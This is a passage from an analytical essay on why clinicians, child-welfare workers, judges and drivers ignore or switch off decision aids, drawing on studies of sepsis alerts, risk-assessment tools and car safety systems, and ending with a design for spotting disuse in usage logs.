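The most common complaint is that staff already knew what the alert told them. In Philadelphia, only 24% of nurses and 13% of prescribers found anything new about the patient after responding to the alert, and more than half of each group didn't change their view of the patient's risk. Yet the model was a reasonably strong predictor of severe sepsis. *Clinician Perception of the Effectiveness of an Automated Early Warning System*, an earlier conference abstract on the same system, reports a positive likelihood ratio of 13, which means a patient heading for severe sepsis was 13 times as likely to trigger the alert as another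 patient. At Penn State, 46 of the 67 dissatisfied trainees complained of alerts for patients who were already on treatment. One Boston clinician said of the sepsis flag, "I don't think I've ever caught new sepsis because of it."

Penn State's menu let trainees explain that a patient needed no treatment because, for example, they suspected a cause other than infection, the patient had just had surgery, or they planned comfort care. It had no entry for a patient already on treatment, and 23 of the 67 trainees asked for one. This was their second most common complaint, and an analyst who studied only the reasons recorded in the log would have missed it.

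Their most common complaint was that the alert was wrong. Some of these errors are predictable. The Chicago clinicians mentioned patients recovering from surgery, and an English nurse described a trauma ward where the injuries themselves set off the alert. Yet the Boston clinicians said they would accept false alarms for something as serious as sepsis. In terms of the response rule, they thought a useful alert was worth many wasted checks. They objected because they could hardly remember a useful alert.

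Staff also disagree about which alerts are wrong. In Philadelphia, nurses thought the patient had sepsis in 13% of their responses, and prescribers in 40% of theirs. The two groups didn't respond to exactly the same alerts, but the gap is wide enough that a nurse calling an alert false is poor evidence that a prescriber would agree.

An alert can be badly timed because it interrupts or because it comes too soon. Half of the dissatisfied Penn State trainees disliked being stopped as they opened a chart, and the Chicago clinicians found alerts on mobile computers especially disruptive in emergencies. The Philadelphia abstract hints that alerts can come too soon. The share of prescribers who found the alert helpful rose from 13% within six hours to 33% after 48 hours, perhaps because the patient's illness had become obvious by then. But only 30 of the 83 prescribers who answered the first survey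 answered the second. About 11 people found the alert helpful in the first survey and 10 in the second, so the whole rise could be due to satisfied prescribers answering again while the others dropped out.

Some alerts go to people who have little use for them. Nurses in Philadelphia called the alert helpful in 42% of responses and prescribers in 16%, and nurses were about three times as likely to report that it changed the patient's care. In England, staff said the alerts mattered less to senior doctors and in intensive care, where experienced staff watch each patient closely. Junior staff said the alerts gave them confidence to investigate and call for help. At Penn State, 27 of the 80 trainees who knew the alert had also heard about it from a nurse, so they dealt with the same warning twice.

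Clinicians sometimes found it too much trouble to check an alert. Epic's alert in Chicago didn't make clear why it had fired, and one nurse said this made it harder to discuss the patient with a doctor. All five clinicians who saw the alert at most once a day viewed it favourably, but only one of the five who saw it more often did. Doctors also viewed it less favourably than nurses did, and ten people are too few to tell whether frequency or profession made the difference.

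The English study suggests that how staff respond to an alert also depends on the hospital. One trust's alert used the St John sepsis algorithm, which was also the basis of Penn State's. At Penn State, 62 of 80 trainees called the alert unhelpful, but staff at the English trust seemed to use theirs fairly well. That trust had cut its other pop-ups, held weekly meetings to improve the alert, and had a team of nurses available day and night to help with deteriorating patients. However, the study's collaborators at each trust invited the participants, and no junior doctors took part. Junior doctors are the closest match to the Penn State trainees and might have been just as critical.

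Khan and Schnipper also spoke to the people who manage alerts. Clinicians considered an alert good if it changed a patient's care, whereas the hospital's information systems administration counted it as successful if it fired as designed. One member of that team considered 20% acceptance very good. The team's monthly review usually covered only alerts that users accepted 1% of the time or less, so an alert that staff dismissed 97% of the time might never come up. Staff could leave comments, most of which were angry, but the hospital retired at most two alerts a month out of thousands. At that rate, retiring 1,000 would take more than 40 years. Staff who silently ignore alerts may therefore include people who complained earlier and stopped, as well as people who never complained.

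### Sepsis Watch and the nurses who carried its warnings

After staff ignored most of the notifications from an earlier pop-up, Duke University Hospital tried putting people between the model and the doctors. Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019), in *The Human Body is a Black Box*, describe the new system, Sepsis Watch, which works as follows:

1. Every hour, a deep-learning model estimates the risk that each patient in the emergency department will develop sepsis. A tablet app displays high-risk patients in red and those who already meet the criteria in black.
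2. A nurse on the hospital's rapid response team, working away from the department, phones the senior emergency doctor about each red or black patient.
3. The doctor decides whether the patient needs treatment for sepsis.
4. If so, the nurse follows the patient in the app until the department has completed the recommended treatment.

The last step was there because Duke's clinicians thought most failures in sepsis care came from poor follow-up rather than missed diagnoses. The model still gave mostly false alarms, with a PPV of 20% at the threshold for a red card.

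The nurses soon took on work that nobody had planned, such as reading the patient's chart before phoning so that they could answer the doctor's questions. For *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020) interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency doctors. They found that nurses also saved up several patients for one call, avoided phoning before shift changes, and asked whether it was a good time to talk. In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins call this repair work and argue that organisations tend to overlook and undervalue it. A WIRED article, *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, gives the nurses much of the credit for the tool's survival.

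The doctors were less enthusiastic than the nurses. One said that a call from Sepsis Watch came an hour after every order for blood cultures. Another described every call as "completely disruptive to workflow". Some thought the tool would be more useful to trainees or smaller hospitals. Nurses recalled doctors who feared a lawsuit if they declined to treat a patient who later developed sepsis. Even so, doctors said a person on the phone got their attention in a way that pop-ups did not.

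Duke used these interviews to change the procedure. Nurses no longer had to call about patients whose doctors had clearly ruled out sepsis or already started treatment. This could make the remaining calls more useful. Suppose the app displays 100 red cards and 20 of those patients have sepsis. The doctors are already treating 12 of the 20 and have ruled out sepsis in 40 of the other patients. If the nurse calls about everyone, eight of the 100 calls concern a case the doctors have missed. Under the new procedure, she makes 48 calls and the same eight are useful, or one in six. The share of useful calls roughly doubles, which gives doctors more reason to answer even though the model is no more accurate.

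Most of the checking is still needed, but nurses now do it. This can cause delay. Some nurses didn't feel confident enough to call until more results had come in, although the model predicted sepsis well within the first hour. A hospital that copied the software without paying for the nurses might well end up with another ignored alert.

Sepsis Watch's continued use is not evidence that it helped patients, and neither study measured whether it did. The nurses monitored the app because it was their job, so their steady use was not a free choice. Sendak and colleagues built the tool, and four of the 15 people interviewed had helped to develop it, so both accounts may be somewhat too favorable.

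### Workarounds that look like correct use

Much of the research on workarounds concerns barcode systems for giving medicines, which are not AI tools. A nurse scans the patient's wristband and the medicine's packaging, and the software checks that the patient, drug, dose, route and time match the order.

Koppel and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, shadowed nurses at two hospitals, interviewed staff at five, sat in on meetings and analysed override logs. They identified 15 types of workaround and 31 causes, many of them mundane, such as torn labels, wristbands that patients had chewed or soaked, flat batteries and patchy wireless coverage. *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration*, the protocol for a later study, gives two examples of workarounds: nurses attached copies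 of patients' barcodes to computer carts, and they scanned several patients' medicines in advance and carried them around together.

Such a workaround could produce a perfect record even when a patient gets the wrong medicine. Suppose a patient's wristband won't scan, so a nurse prints a second barcode and tapes it to her cart. On the next round, she scans the copy and the medicine in the corridor. The software finds a match and records that the right patient got the right drug at the right time, even if she then walks to the wrong bed.

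The hospitals' logs showed that nurses overrode the system's alerts for about 4% of patients and 10% of medicines. The logs recorded these overrides, but counted a scan of the barcode on the cart as a success. If a manager pressed nurses to reduce overrides, they might scan the cart more often instead, which is more dangerous.

These workarounds are also weak evidence that nurses reject the system's purpose. A nurse with an unreadable wristband wants to give the medicine to the right patient as much as the system's designers do. Better wristbands might be enough to restore proper use, whereas better hardware would achieve little for a sepsis alert that repeats what the doctor already knows.

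Nurses often know that they are breaking the rules, so they are unlikely to volunteer the details. In *I know I shouldn't but …*, a study of electronic medication records, researchers observed nurses memorising patients' details, or giving medicines from a printout and signing for them in the system before or afterwards. For *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, researchers in four Dutch hospitals used disguised observation, which conceals what the observer is looking for. *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, a review of such research, includes a study in which nurses avoided having to report errors by redefining what counted as an error, a practice that neither a log nor an incident report could reveal.

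### Looking at an AI's output without using it

Radiologists can leave an AI tool switched on, look at its results, and still decide as if it weren't there. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied three departments of a large American hospital where radiologists used AI tools to help diagnose breast cancer, diagnose lung cancer or assess children's bone age. In all three, the AI often disagreed with the radiologist's first opinion without giving a reason, which left the radiologist less certain.

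Radiologists in only one of the three departments consistently used the AI's results in their final judgements. When the AI disagreed with them, they looked for ways to relate its finding to what they could see for themselves. Radiologists in the other two departments set the results aside instead. Counts of how often people opened the tool could have been similar in all three departments. The departments had different tools and tasks, so the fieldwork can't show that the extra effort would have been worthwhile everywhere.

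Duke's experience with Sepsis Watch suggests that clinicians will use an AI tool that doesn't explain its output, though some will still want reasons. The tool gave none for its scores, and its developers argue that they won clinicians' trust in other ways, such as testing the model on local data, involving staff in the design and leaving the diagnosis to doctors. Some doctors still asked why the model had flagged a patient. The nurses' unplanned chart reviews provided a substitute for an explanation, but they took time. Some staff also came up with their own explanations. According to the WIRED article, one nurse wrongly believed that the model searched records for keywords, and a doctor advised colleagues to trust it because it was probably smarter than clinicians. The developers changed how they trained staff after hearing this. Without the interviews, they might have mistaken the doctor's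 use of the tool for well-founded trust.

### Nurses who can't opt out

Nurses are often not free to stop using AI tools, although the argument from disuse to misalignment assumes that people are. Wells and Park (2026) illustrate this in *AI Comes for Nursing*, a report for the AI Now Institute, an advocacy and research group critical of the AI industry. They describe a fictional nurse, Susan, whose day combines the experiences of real nurses. She works a shift she had asked not to work, because she could find nobody able to override the AI scheduling system. On the ward she corrects AI-written summaries and orders, and by morning she has dealt with at least eight kinds of AI. Her usage data would wrongly suggest that she is enthusiastic about these tools.

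Wells and Park drew on focus groups with nurses, and also report that some nurses are resisting the tools. A composite character can't show how common any of this is, and an institute that is arguing for a position has a reason to choose the more troubling stories. The accounts are most useful for showing how nurses can experience compulsory use.

Named nurses give similar accounts in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, estimates that half of the alerts from a central monitoring team are false, but hospital policy requires staff to evaluate every one. The response rate there could therefore be close to 100% even if nurses thought little of the alerts. Kaiser says it tests its tools rigorously and that care teams make the decisions.

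It can be hard for a nurse to refuse an order prompted by an alert, even with good reason. Adam Hart, a hospital nurse in Nevada, was helping out in the emergency department when a sepsis alert prompted the nurse in charge to order intravenous fluids for a woman with very low blood pressure. Hart saw that she had a dialysis catheter and refused because he feared the fluid would end up in her lungs. A doctor stepped in and chose a drug that raised her blood pressure without adding fluid. The hospital would not comment. If Hart's account is right, this was an appropriate override, but an audit of whether staff gave the recommended fluids could count it as a failure.

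At UC Davis Health, also in California, nurses piloted BioButton, a chest sensor that monitored vital signs. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative, found its alerts vague and said that nurses noticed deterioration in the sickest patients much faster. The hospital dropped the device after about a year, saying the alerts offered no clear advantage over its existing monitors. Because the hospital and Beebe agree that the alerts added little, this is better evidence than her complaint alone. Beebe's union contract also entitled her to a formal discussion before the rollout, a way to raise concerns that most staff lack.

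### Checking the reasons people give

Small samples are better for finding reasons than for counting them. If 30% of clinicians at a hospital share a complaint, there is a 97% chance that at least one of ten randomly chosen interviewees will have it (1 − 0.7¹⁰). If only 5% share it, the chance is about 40%. The ten Chicago interviews therefore probably found most of the common reasons there, but they can't show which reason accounts for most of the dismissals.

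That calculation assumes a random sample, and none of these studies had one. The Boston researchers emailed about 444 clinicians and got four positive replies, then recruited 11 more whom colleagues had suggested. Khan and Schnipper acknowledge that people with strong opinions may have been more likely to take part. The Chicago study accepted only people who had dealt with the alert in the past month. That rule excludes few people when the alert is a pop-up, but for an opt-in tool it would exclude everyone who had given up on it before then.

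Clinicians may also give a respectable reason for something they did out of habit. Saying "I already knew" is less embarrassing than admitting they didn't read something, and some who say it probably didn't know. An English outreach nurse said staff on some wards resisted her team's help because they assumed they would have noticed any patient with sepsis, though she thought the evidence contradicted this. The interviewer can also affect the answers. A senior doctor interviewed the Boston clinicians, most of whom were trainees or advanced practice staff.

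Clinicians' opinions of an alert are also a poor guide to its effects. *Clinicians Are Skeptical of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis* describes a staff survey about another warning system. Staff reported changing the care of about half the patients, most often by monitoring them more closely, but fewer than half of the staff called the alert helpful. They may have thought the extra monitoring was unnecessary, or given the alert too little credit for prompting it.

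Researchers can check some stated reasons against the patient's record. If a doctor says she dismissed an alert because she had already started treatment, the antibiotic order should have an earlier time stamp than the alert. But a senior doctor in one of the English trusts described records in which the nursing notes showed that staff had given antibiotics about an hour before the system showed a prescription at 13:30 and a dose at 13:31. Staff had apparently treated the patient first and filled in the system afterwards. If an alert had fired between the treatment and the system entry, the time stamps would have wrongly contradicted a doctor who said she had already started treatment.

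## Evidence from courts, child welfare and cars

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from hospitals, where staff are short of time and must divide their attention between alerts and patients. Child-welfare workers, judges and drivers use decision aids under very different conditions, but they also leave much of the advice unused, for many of the same reasons as doctors and nurses.

### Wrong scores on a child-welfare hotline

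When someone phones the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016, workers have seen a score from 1 to 20, which is the highest that either of two models gives any child on the call. One model estimates the chance that the authorities will place the child outside the home, and the other estimates the chance that someone will call about the child again. If the placement score is 18 or more, the tool labels the call a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker can decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval.

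De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied what workers did when some of the scores were wrong. A fault made database queries return zeros for some of the facts about a family, so the tool displayed scores that were too low or too high. The researchers later calculated what each score should have been and found that most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right. The fault created a natural experiment, because the researchers could compare cases with right and wrong scores without deliberately showing workers false scores about real children, which would have been unethical.

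| What the worker saw | What the tool should have displayed | Share of calls investigated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score of 11 to 15 | A higher score | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | The same score or a lower one | About 30% |
| "Mandatory" label | No label | 57% |
| "Mandatory" label | Either (all labelled calls) | 66% |

Workers investigated families whose scores were too low at about twice the rate of other families with the same displayed score, so they were not simply following the score. The extra investigations seem to have gone to the right families, because the county opened a case for more than half of the under-scored families it investigated, compared with 15% of the others in that score range.

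Other explanations for ignoring a tool, such as fatigue, overconfidence or hostility to algorithms, don't fit this pattern, because they would have led workers to ignore right and wrong scores alike. The study is therefore unusually strong evidence that people's departures from a tool can contain information about its errors.

However, the fault mainly affected families with something on record, since zero was the correct entry for the rest. Workers could still see the correct records in the county's system, so a worker who read them and never looked at the score would have produced the same pattern. The study therefore shows that workers knew things the displayed score left out, but not that they noticed the score was wrong.

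Workers were still using the tool, though. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after its introduction, but they chose different calls. The share investigated among calls with a correctly calculated placement score of 18 or more rose from 58% to 71%.

Each override is still weak evidence of an error. Workers overrode 34% of all "mandatory" labels and 43% of the wrong ones. If one label in ten was wrong, they overrode 33% of the correct labels, and only about one overridden label in eight was wrong. A manager could not have found the fault by looking at a few overrides, but might have found it by reviewing several hundred.

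Call workers did better than the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, who made worse decisions when they saw wrong predictions. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the call workers had learned the job before the tool existed and were used to interpreting the raw records. They question whether workers hired later would do as well. If not, the county's protection against wrong scores could weaken as experienced staff leave.

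### Immediate danger and long-term risk

A worker can also have good reason to depart from a correct score. Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka (2026), in *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare*, describe a mismatch that earlier child welfare studies found, including work by Kawakami and colleagues. Workers may care most about whether a child is in danger now, while the tool predicts whether someone will report the family again in the longer term.

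Suppose a neighbour reports that a toddler is alone in a flat tonight, and the family has no history with the authorities. The score may be low, but the worker should obviously send someone. The next call is about a teenager who has missed a week of school, and the family's long record gives it a high score. The worker may reasonably decide that a visit can wait. An auditor who compared her decisions with the scores would count both as errors. One who checked the scores against later events might even find both scores accurate, since the toddler's family might never come to the authorities' attention again.

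More accurate predictions of the same outcome would not fix this. The county would have to predict something closer to immediate danger, or tell workers to use the score only for the longer-term part of the decision. De-Arteaga and colleagues similarly separate trust from adherence. A worker can trust a tool to measure one kind of risk and still decide that another kind matters more in the case at hand.

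This mismatch also limits what the natural experiment can show. The researchers judged overrides mainly against the score the tool should have displayed, which predicts placement and repeat calls. Some overrides that looked mistaken by that standard may have been right for the child.

### Judges who ignored a risk tool

Pennsylvania's courts introduced a sentencing tool in July 2020. It adds up points for factors such as age and previous convictions to estimate the risk that a person will be convicted again within three years of leaving prison. Judges never see the total. If the risk is low or high, the words "Additional Information" appear on the sentencing form as a suggestion that the judge order a report on the defendant's background. The report is meant to help the judge decide whether the defendant could receive an alternative to the usual sentence.

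For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 judges in five counties. Only two regularly consulted the tool, and neither could remember it ever changing a decision to order a report. Just 17% of the judges she approached took part, and she discloses that she has joined campaigns against such technology. But the state's sentencing commission, which developed the tool, also found no change in how often judges ordered reports. Actual use may be even lower than the interviews suggest, because some judges declined to take part, saying they knew nothing about the tool.

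Her interviews help separate several explanations.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What Pruss found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objection in principle | Supporters of risk assessment use the tool | Only one of four strong supporters did |
| Indifference | Judges want different information | Over half did |
| Local habit | Judges order reports as they did before | They did |
| Lack of awareness | Judges who know the tool find it useful | Even regular users could recall no effect |

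Many judges objected to risk assessment in principle. About half worried that a formula would overlook the defendant's humanity, and one said they were "elected to be a judge, not a robot". But these objections mostly came up only when Pruss asked about concerns, and a small majority of the judges supported risk assessment at some stage of the criminal process. Most of its strongest supporters also ignored this tool, which objection in principle can't explain.

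Indifference explains more of the disuse. Judges most often said they didn't use the tool because it was useless. Nearly half thought little of the reports it recommended, since in many counties these contained only what a judge could learn by talking to the defendant. The commission had also removed the risk scores and detailed charts that judges would have seen, after receiving more than 100 mostly hostile public submissions. This made the tool less objectionable but left judges with less information to use.

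Local habit made the remaining advice redundant. Some judges ordered a report for every trial case, some only for serious ones, and some almost never. Judges who always ordered a report learned nothing new from the suggestion to order one, and judges who never did probably didn't value what it contained. The suggestion could matter only to undecided judges, and none of the judges Pruss interviewed wanted to change their practice.

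Several judges barely knew the tool existed, so they could not have rejected it. Some asked Pruss to show them where the recommendation appeared on the form. One phoned a supervising judge during the interview to check whether their county used such a tool. The commission blamed the pandemic for disrupting its training.

Ignoring the tool may also have spared some defendants time in jail. A report can take 60 days or longer, and one judge refused to keep a defendant waiting another eight weeks "because some computer program said so". Here, disuse protected the defendant, whereas a nurse who ignores a correct sepsis alert puts the patient at risk.

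### The fading effect in Kentucky

Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) evaluated a risk tool for bail decisions in Kentucky. According to the summary of her results in Esthappan's *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2024), judges' use of the tool rose sharply and then, as the bureaucracy's initial support for it waned, fell just as sharply.

A rise and fall in usage like this could have two explanations. Judges may have tried the tool and decided it wasn't useful. Or official pressure may have caused the rise, in which case the judges may never have thought the tool useful, and the fall would show only that the pressure had eased. A researcher could separate the two explanations by comparing courts where official support continued with courts where it lapsed. A steady decline in both would suggest that judges had lost faith in the tool.

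Fear of blame can also reduce use. Esthappan cites research in which judges became more likely to depart from risk scores by being harsher after a shocking event, such as the arrest of an unrelated released defendant for a violent crime, even though the tool had not changed. A judge may face public anger for releasing someone dangerous, but few people learn when a judge has detained someone harmless.

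Departures from a tool's recommendations can also reflect prejudice. Pruss cites a study of Kentucky in which judges overrode recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. She also cites a study of a child-neglect tool in Pennsylvania in which call workers did the opposite, narrowing the gap between the tool's treatment of Black and white children. Counting overrides would not show whether they widened or narrowed racial disparities.

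Evidence that judges use a score can be just as ambiguous. Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large American courts and found that they invoked risk scores selectively, to justify punitive decisions. Counting how often judges mention the score would therefore exaggerate its influence. Agreement with the tool is no better a measure. In a national survey Esthappan cites, 79% of judges said they always or often decided in line with the recommendation. But if a tool recommends release for 80% of defendants, and a judge who never looks at it also releases 80%, they will agree in 68% of cases by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and more often if both consider the defendant's criminal record.

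Some court staff adjust what they enter until the score matches their own view of the defendant, which makes their agreement with the tool look even higher.

### Which safety features drivers leave on

Drivers can switch off many of their cars' safety features. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, checks the settings of cars that arrive at dealerships for servicing. It looks at features that stay off until the driver switches them back on, so the setting records a lasting choice without relying on the driver's memory.

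IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* describes an early study of Hondas. Lane departure warning, which alerts drivers who drift out of their lane, was switched on in only a third of the cars. Forward collision warning, which alerts drivers when they are about to hit the vehicle ahead, was on in all but one.

Comparing two features in the same cars controls for anything about the driver that applies equally to both, such as age, patience, driving skill and general attitude to technology. Drivers who disliked all warnings would have switched off both, but only one car had its collision warning off, so such drivers can't explain why two-thirds of the cars had lane warnings off. The cause must be the features themselves or what drivers believed about them.

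The comparison doesn't control for how the manufacturer set up each feature, such as how easy it is to switch off or whether it was on when the car was delivered. It also can't show whether drivers respond to a warning that they leave on.

The most likely reason is that lane warnings go off far more often in normal driving. *Drivers’ use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention* (Cox, Reagan and Cicchino, 2024) notes that drivers often change lanes without signalling, which triggers the alert. The alert is technically correct because the car is leaving its lane, but the driver already knows that. Clinicians similarly complain about sepsis alerts for patients they are already treating.

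Drivers also kept the feature with the better safety record. According to research that Cox and colleagues cite, collision warning combined with automatic braking cuts front-to-rear crashes by up to half, while lane warnings cut the crashes they target by only 3% to 11%. But the lane figures come from cars fitted with the system, whether or not it was on. If it was on in half of them, and those drivers were otherwise similar to the rest, an active system would cut those crashes by about 6% to 22%. Disuse therefore makes a tool look less effective than it is, which can seem to justify leaving it off.

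### Newer figures for cars

American drivers now keep lane systems on much more often. IIHS found them on in 51% of vehicles from nine manufacturers in 2016, and Cox and colleagues found them on in 87% of 2,384 vehicles from six manufacturers in 2023. Mazdas and Volvos, whose owners rarely switch the systems off, made up about two-thirds of the newer sample, which accounts for some of the increase. But use also rose among Ford, Honda and Volvo owners, and was already near its maximum among Mazda owners.

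In IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024), Cox attributes the rise partly to designs that are "a little harder to turn off and a lot less annoying". Many newer systems vibrate instead of beeping, and nearly all can steer the car back into its lane, so they probably serve drivers better. Some manufacturers have also moved the off switch from a button into a menu. This doesn't make the system more useful to the driver, but systems with this design were 15% more likely to be on.

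Factory settings can have a similar effect. Only 14% of cars that could sound an alarm when the driver exceeded the speed limit had the alarm on, while 70% of cars with speed warnings had at least a visual warning on. According to the manual for one Mazda model, its speed warnings are off when the car leaves the factory, and 2% of Mazdas had the alarm on. Many Mazda owners may never have heard the alarm, so low use doesn't necessarily mean that drivers rejected the noise.

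European surveys show more switching off of safety systems than the American observations of 2023 do. MdynamiX's *Assessment of Advanced Driver Assistance and Dynamic Control Assistance Systems (ADAS/DCAS)* (2025), commissioned by the motoring federation FIA, covers almost 13,500 responses. Which?'s *Car safety tech driving motorists round the bend* reports on a January 2025 survey of 1,561 British car owners. ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) reports on a survey of more than 500 truck drivers.

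| Source | Method | Lane system off | Collision warning or emergency braking off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IIHS, 2016 | Observation | 49% | 7% |
| Cox and colleagues, 2023 | Observation | 13% | 4% |
| MdynamiX, Europe | Survey | 31% | Not reported |
| Which?, Britain | Survey | 42% at least sometimes | 34% at least sometimes |
| ETSC, German trucks | Survey | 56% | 5% |

Drivers switched off lane systems more often than front crash prevention wherever researchers measured both, which suggests that the early Honda result was not specific to Honda. The rates are harder to compare across studies, because a driver who switches a system off once a month on a narrow road would count as switching it off in the British survey, but would probably have it on when an American observer checked.

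In the MdynamiX survey, 12.8% of drivers switched off adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. More than twice that share switched off lane keeping. Lane keeping performed especially poorly on country roads and in bad weather, where researchers expect the greatest safety gains. A driver who switches it off on a country road may be responding sensibly to its faults, but she also gives up any help it could offer there.

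### Causes that recur across settings

Reinmund and colleagues identified eleven recurring problems in health and social care by combining fieldwork at an English organisation, 22 long-running studies of tools in use, and workshops with 15 practitioners. For *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people from medicine, law, journalism and the public sector. They grouped the influences on AI use into the person's background, their view of the AI, the consequences for them, and the effects they expect on others.

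Several causes appear in both the hospital evidence and at least one other setting.

| Cause | Hospitals | Child welfare and courts | Cars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The user already knows | Sepsis alerts for patients on treatment | Reports that repeat what the defendant can tell the judge | Lane alerts during deliberate lane changes |
| The tool predicts the wrong thing | Alerts based on signs of inflammation | Long-term risk when the worker needs to judge immediate danger | No clear example |
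| The output doesn't reach the user | Medical histories that nurses had no time to print | A recommendation that judges couldn't find on the form | Visual speed warnings that drivers overlook |
| Users lack training | Trainees who didn't know about the sepsis advisor | Judges whose training the pandemic disrupted | Truck drivers, 32% of whom had no briefing |

The first cause is the best supported because it appears in every setting. A more accurate model would not necessarily remove it. The two cross-sector studies provide less independent support than they seem to, because Reinmund and colleagues reviewed some of the studies already discussed here, including the research on Sepsis Watch and on radiologists who set AI results aside. Neither cross-sector study measured how much disuse each cause accounts for.

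Professional accountability matters more in law than in cars. A lawyer told Yu and colleagues that she could cross-examine an expert witness about a defendant's risk, but could not question a score in the same way. Answering that objection would require changing the tool or court procedure so that lawyers could challenge how the score was produced. A more accurate score would still leave them unable to do so.

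### When an organisation abandons a tool

An organisation's decision to drop a tool is distinct from its users quietly giving up on it, and often has different causes. Yu and colleagues separate an organisation's choice to buy a tool from an individual's choice to consult it. Of ten papers they surveyed on organisations' choices, all mentioned problems with data, five mentioned governance or regulation, and four mentioned saving money or time. A hospital might therefore drop a tool because the licence costs too much, even though its nurses like it. Usage would fall to zero overnight, but nobody could tell from that drop whether the tool had helped the nurses.

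The opposite happened in Pennsylvania, where the courts kept a tool that almost no judge used. A 2010 state law required the sentencing commission to produce one, and the tool satisfied the law whether or not judges read its recommendations. The commission had spent nearly a decade developing it, and ignoring it caused no trouble that might have forced a review.

When organisations stop using a tool, someone has usually complained first. Nurses complained before Michigan paused its sepsis alerts, and a nurse at UC Davis Health criticised the BioButton sensor before the hospital dropped it. Abandoned tools therefore over-represent cases in which users complained, which makes them a poor sample for studying silent disuse.

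By contrast, most car manufacturers in the study by Cox and colleagues either no longer let drivers switch off automatic emergency braking or switch it back on each time the car starts. This probably prevents crashes, but it also removes evidence of what drivers want. Only 293 of the 2,384 vehicles still had a braking setting that could record a driver's lasting choice.

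## Detecting disuse from usage data

Hospital software can record every alert and what staff did afterwards, whereas a car's settings menu records one lasting choice per driver. A hospital can use these records to notice when staff are giving up on a tool, and sometimes to work out why. The response rate alone isn't enough, because it falls both when staff learn which alerts to skip and when they stop looking at any of them.

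### What to record

The design below combines methods that researchers have mostly tried one at a time.

1. Log every occasion on which someone could have used the tool, including those on which nobody did.
2. For each occasion, record whether the output appeared, whether anyone opened it, how long they took to respond, what reason they gave and what they did next for the patient.
3. Fix a baseline once the novelty has worn off.
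4. Track changes from the baseline by user, unit, shift and type of alert.
5. Every month, have clinicians review a random sample of cases, including some in which staff ignored the alert.
6. If the response changes, run comparisons that can separate the likely causes.

Counting the occasions for using a tool matters most when the tool is opt-in, because it leaves no record when nobody opens it. For a sepsis calculator, the hospital might count every visit in which a patient had both a fever and a fast heart rate. For a pop-up alert, it should count every time a patient met the alert's conditions, even when muting kept the alert off the screen.

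Repeated alerts for the same patient should usually count as one occasion. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* covers seven cancer clinics, where an alert about screening patients for smoking fired an average of 2.7 times per completion, ranging from 1.0 to 12.7 across clinics. At 12.7 firings per completion, the response rate per firing is only 8%, even if staff eventually screened every patient.

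Each item in the record can mislead, so the hospital needs several of them.

| Item | What it adds | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Display | The software issued the alert | The user may not have noticed it |
| Opening | Someone chose to look | They may not have read it |
| Response time | Very fast dismissals suggest habit | Experienced users recognise an alert at a glance |
| Stated reason | A possible fault in the alert | Users may pick the quickest entry |
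| Next clinical action | A possible effect on care | Staff might have done the same anyway |

In *Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support*, 7 of 12 clinicians did not quickly notice an alert at the side of the screen, and someone had to point it out to them. The reasons staff give for overriding alerts can contain almost no information. At the two Saudi hospitals in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, the most common reason was "physician approved override", which staff chose for 43% of overridden alerts.

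### Two ways to answer 30% of alerts

Suppose a hospital's sepsis tool issues 200 alerts a month, 50 of them correct. At baseline, staff answer 120 of the alerts. A year later, they answer only 60. This drop could have happened in two different ways.

| | Correct alerts answered (of 50) | False alerts answered (of 150) | All alerts answered (of 200) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 45 (90%) | 75 (50%) | 120 (60%) |
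| Better filtering | 45 (90%) | 15 (10%) | 60 (30%) |
| Blanket disregard | 15 (30%) | 45 (30%) | 60 (30%) |

Staff who filter alerts better find as many sepsis patients as before and avoid 60 wasted checks a month. If they instead disregard alerts indiscriminately, they ignore 35 correct alerts rather than five, and they respond to correct and false alerts at the same rate.

A dashboard showing only the overall rate would look the same in both cases. The share of appropriate responses, the basis of the alert fatigue measure described earlier, would not reveal the problem either. It rises from 60% to 90% with better filtering but stays at 60% with blanket disregard, because the additional false alerts that staff ignore offset the correct ones they miss. As with the Seoul alerts, the hospital has to track responses to correct alerts separately.

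### When nobody checked the patient

The hospital might only learn that an alert was correct if someone investigated it. Medical researchers call the resulting distortion verification bias. If the hospital counts an alert as correct only when staff answer it and confirm sepsis, then staff have by definition answered 100% of the known correct alerts, whether they are filtering alerts well or ignoring nearly all of them.

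The tool's apparent accuracy changes instead. With blanket disregard, staff confirm 15 cases a month rather than 45, so the share of alerts that seem correct drops from 22.5% to 7.5%. A manager could easily conclude that the model had deteriorated, when staff had stopped checking.

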